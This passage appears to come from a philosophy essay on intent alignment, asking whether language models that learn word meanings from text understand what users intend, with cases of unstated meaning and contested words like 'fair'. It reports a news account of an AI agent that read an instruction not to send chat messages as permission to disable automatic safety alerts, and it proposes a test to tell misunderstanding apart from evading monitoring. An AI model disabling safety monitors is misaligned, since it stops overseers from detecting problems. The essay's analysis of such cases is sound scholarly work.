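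Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the same distinction in a foreword to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Some readers had taken the essay to predict that superintelligent machines would find human values hard to understand. Yudkowsky replies that the complexity of those values matters because of what somebody would have to get such a machine to *want*. In Herd's view too, a system can learn what people mean by predicting text, but making it act on what they mean takes further engineering. Developers now train models to follow instructions, but also to predict text, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems, and Herd worries that one of these other aims could override following instructions at a critical moment.

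A defender can fairly say that the argument from inheritance concerns only whether the community's part of a request adds to the work, not how to motivate the model. The defender can add that a model that already uses our words is easier to motivate, because developers can state the goal in those words instead of trying to write a formula for it. Herd thinks specifying values in language is much more viable than only training a model to behave in ways that look ethical, though it has technical difficulties of its own.

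That would be a real advantage. But Christiano defines intent alignment entirely by what the system is trying to do. On this argument, inherited reference mainly makes it easier for a system to understand its user, and a system can understand its user very well while trying to do something other than what the user intends.

### What the user left unsaid

A speaker who says "The cops are around the corner" can mean that it is time to leave, though none of those words refers to leaving. Instructions also depend on things their words don't refer to. An office worker who tells an assistant not to make any calls during a meeting doesn't mean to rule out calling the fire brigade if the building is on fire.

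The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes a mistake of roughly this kind from October 2026. An AI agent working on an internal coding task at OpenAI had been told not to send messages on the company's chat app. It took the instruction to cover automatic safety alerts as well, and switched them off. Reference doesn't seem to have been the problem, since an alert in a chat app may well be a message. But whoever gave the instruction presumably wanted the agent to keep quiet, not to stop the security team from hearing about problems.

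The case may also show understanding without motivation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that, according to OpenAI, the agent considered whether to preserve the safeguard before treating the instruction as permission to weaken it. OpenAI had not determined whether its models were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring.

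Researchers could investigate this by giving agents many loosely worded instructions. Reading them too broadly would reduce monitoring in half the cases and increase it in the other half. An agent that merely takes instructions too broadly should make both mistakes about equally often. If an agent made 30 mistakes in 100 cases where they reduced monitoring and 3 in 100 where they increased it, misunderstanding would be a poor explanation.

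The defender's best reply about unstated meaning is that people write a lot about what they expect of one another. Legal judgments, etiquette columns and complaints about careless movers spell out things that the original requests left implicit. A model trained on them could learn that a request for quiet doesn't cover alarms. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that cultural alignment lies beyond the syntax and direct semantics of the training text, because culture also depends on context, subtext and subjective experience. That is a good reason not to expect a model that inherits a word's referent to inherit its cultural setting too. But it doesn't show that text carries no information about that setting, since novels contain subtext and critics write books explaining it.

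Some of what users leave unsaid isn't in any training text, because it is only about them. Someone who asks for a table near the office may have quarrelled with the owner of the nearest restaurant. A model can find this out only by asking, though Mor-Lan and colleagues' results suggest that models usually answer straight away. *Intent alignment seems incoherent* objects that each reply is in ordinary language and brings new ambiguities, so the asking never quite ends. But a model, like a carpenter taking an order for a shelf, can stop asking once the remaining interpretations would all lead it to do the same thing.

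### Words that a community argues about

A manager asks a model to divide a £9,000 bonus fairly among three employees. One of them works 20 hours a week and the other two work 40. Equal shares would give each person £3,000. Shares proportional to hours would give the part-timer £1,800 and the others £3,600 each. People would disagree about which of these divisions is fair.

People in the same office, who speak the same dialect, can disagree about what is fair. With "boot", by contrast, Londoners and Torontonians each have a settled usage, and the model only has to work out which one the user follows. Counting uses of "fair" wouldn't settle the disagreement, since equal shares wouldn't become fair just because 60 per cent of the training text favoured them. Gabriel argues that nobody can work out what AI ought to do from a large body of human data alone, because the people who produced it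 could be mistaken.

Customs can be just as hard to learn from a community. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the mover's boxes contain medical equipment for badly injured patients, and that the vase is a sacred object. The patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want the robot to learn to predict what the people around it would condemn, rather than have developers build in one community's norms, which they think is as impossible as writing a complete contract. This advice is sensible, but it is less helpful when those people would condemn different things.

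A defender can reply that the employees must share a meaning to disagree. If "fair" meant "equal" to one and "in proportion to hours" to another, they would not be disagreeing. On this view, they use one word and dispute what it applies to, as the patient and his doctor did with "arthritis", and a model can inherit the word with the dispute still open. But the doctor had the standing to correct the patient, and it is far from clear who has that standing about fairness. Mandelkern and Linzen could add that any indeterminacy here affects people too, so a human assistant would face the same difficulty.

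The better reply is that intent alignment only requires the model to find out what this manager wants, not to settle what is fair. The model can set out both divisions, explain the case for each and let the manager choose. This works well if the manager has a view, but the manager might answer, "I don't know, that's why I asked. Just do whatever is fair." The model then can't do what the manager intends without taking a position on fairness, which is the kind of problem intent alignment seemed to avoid.
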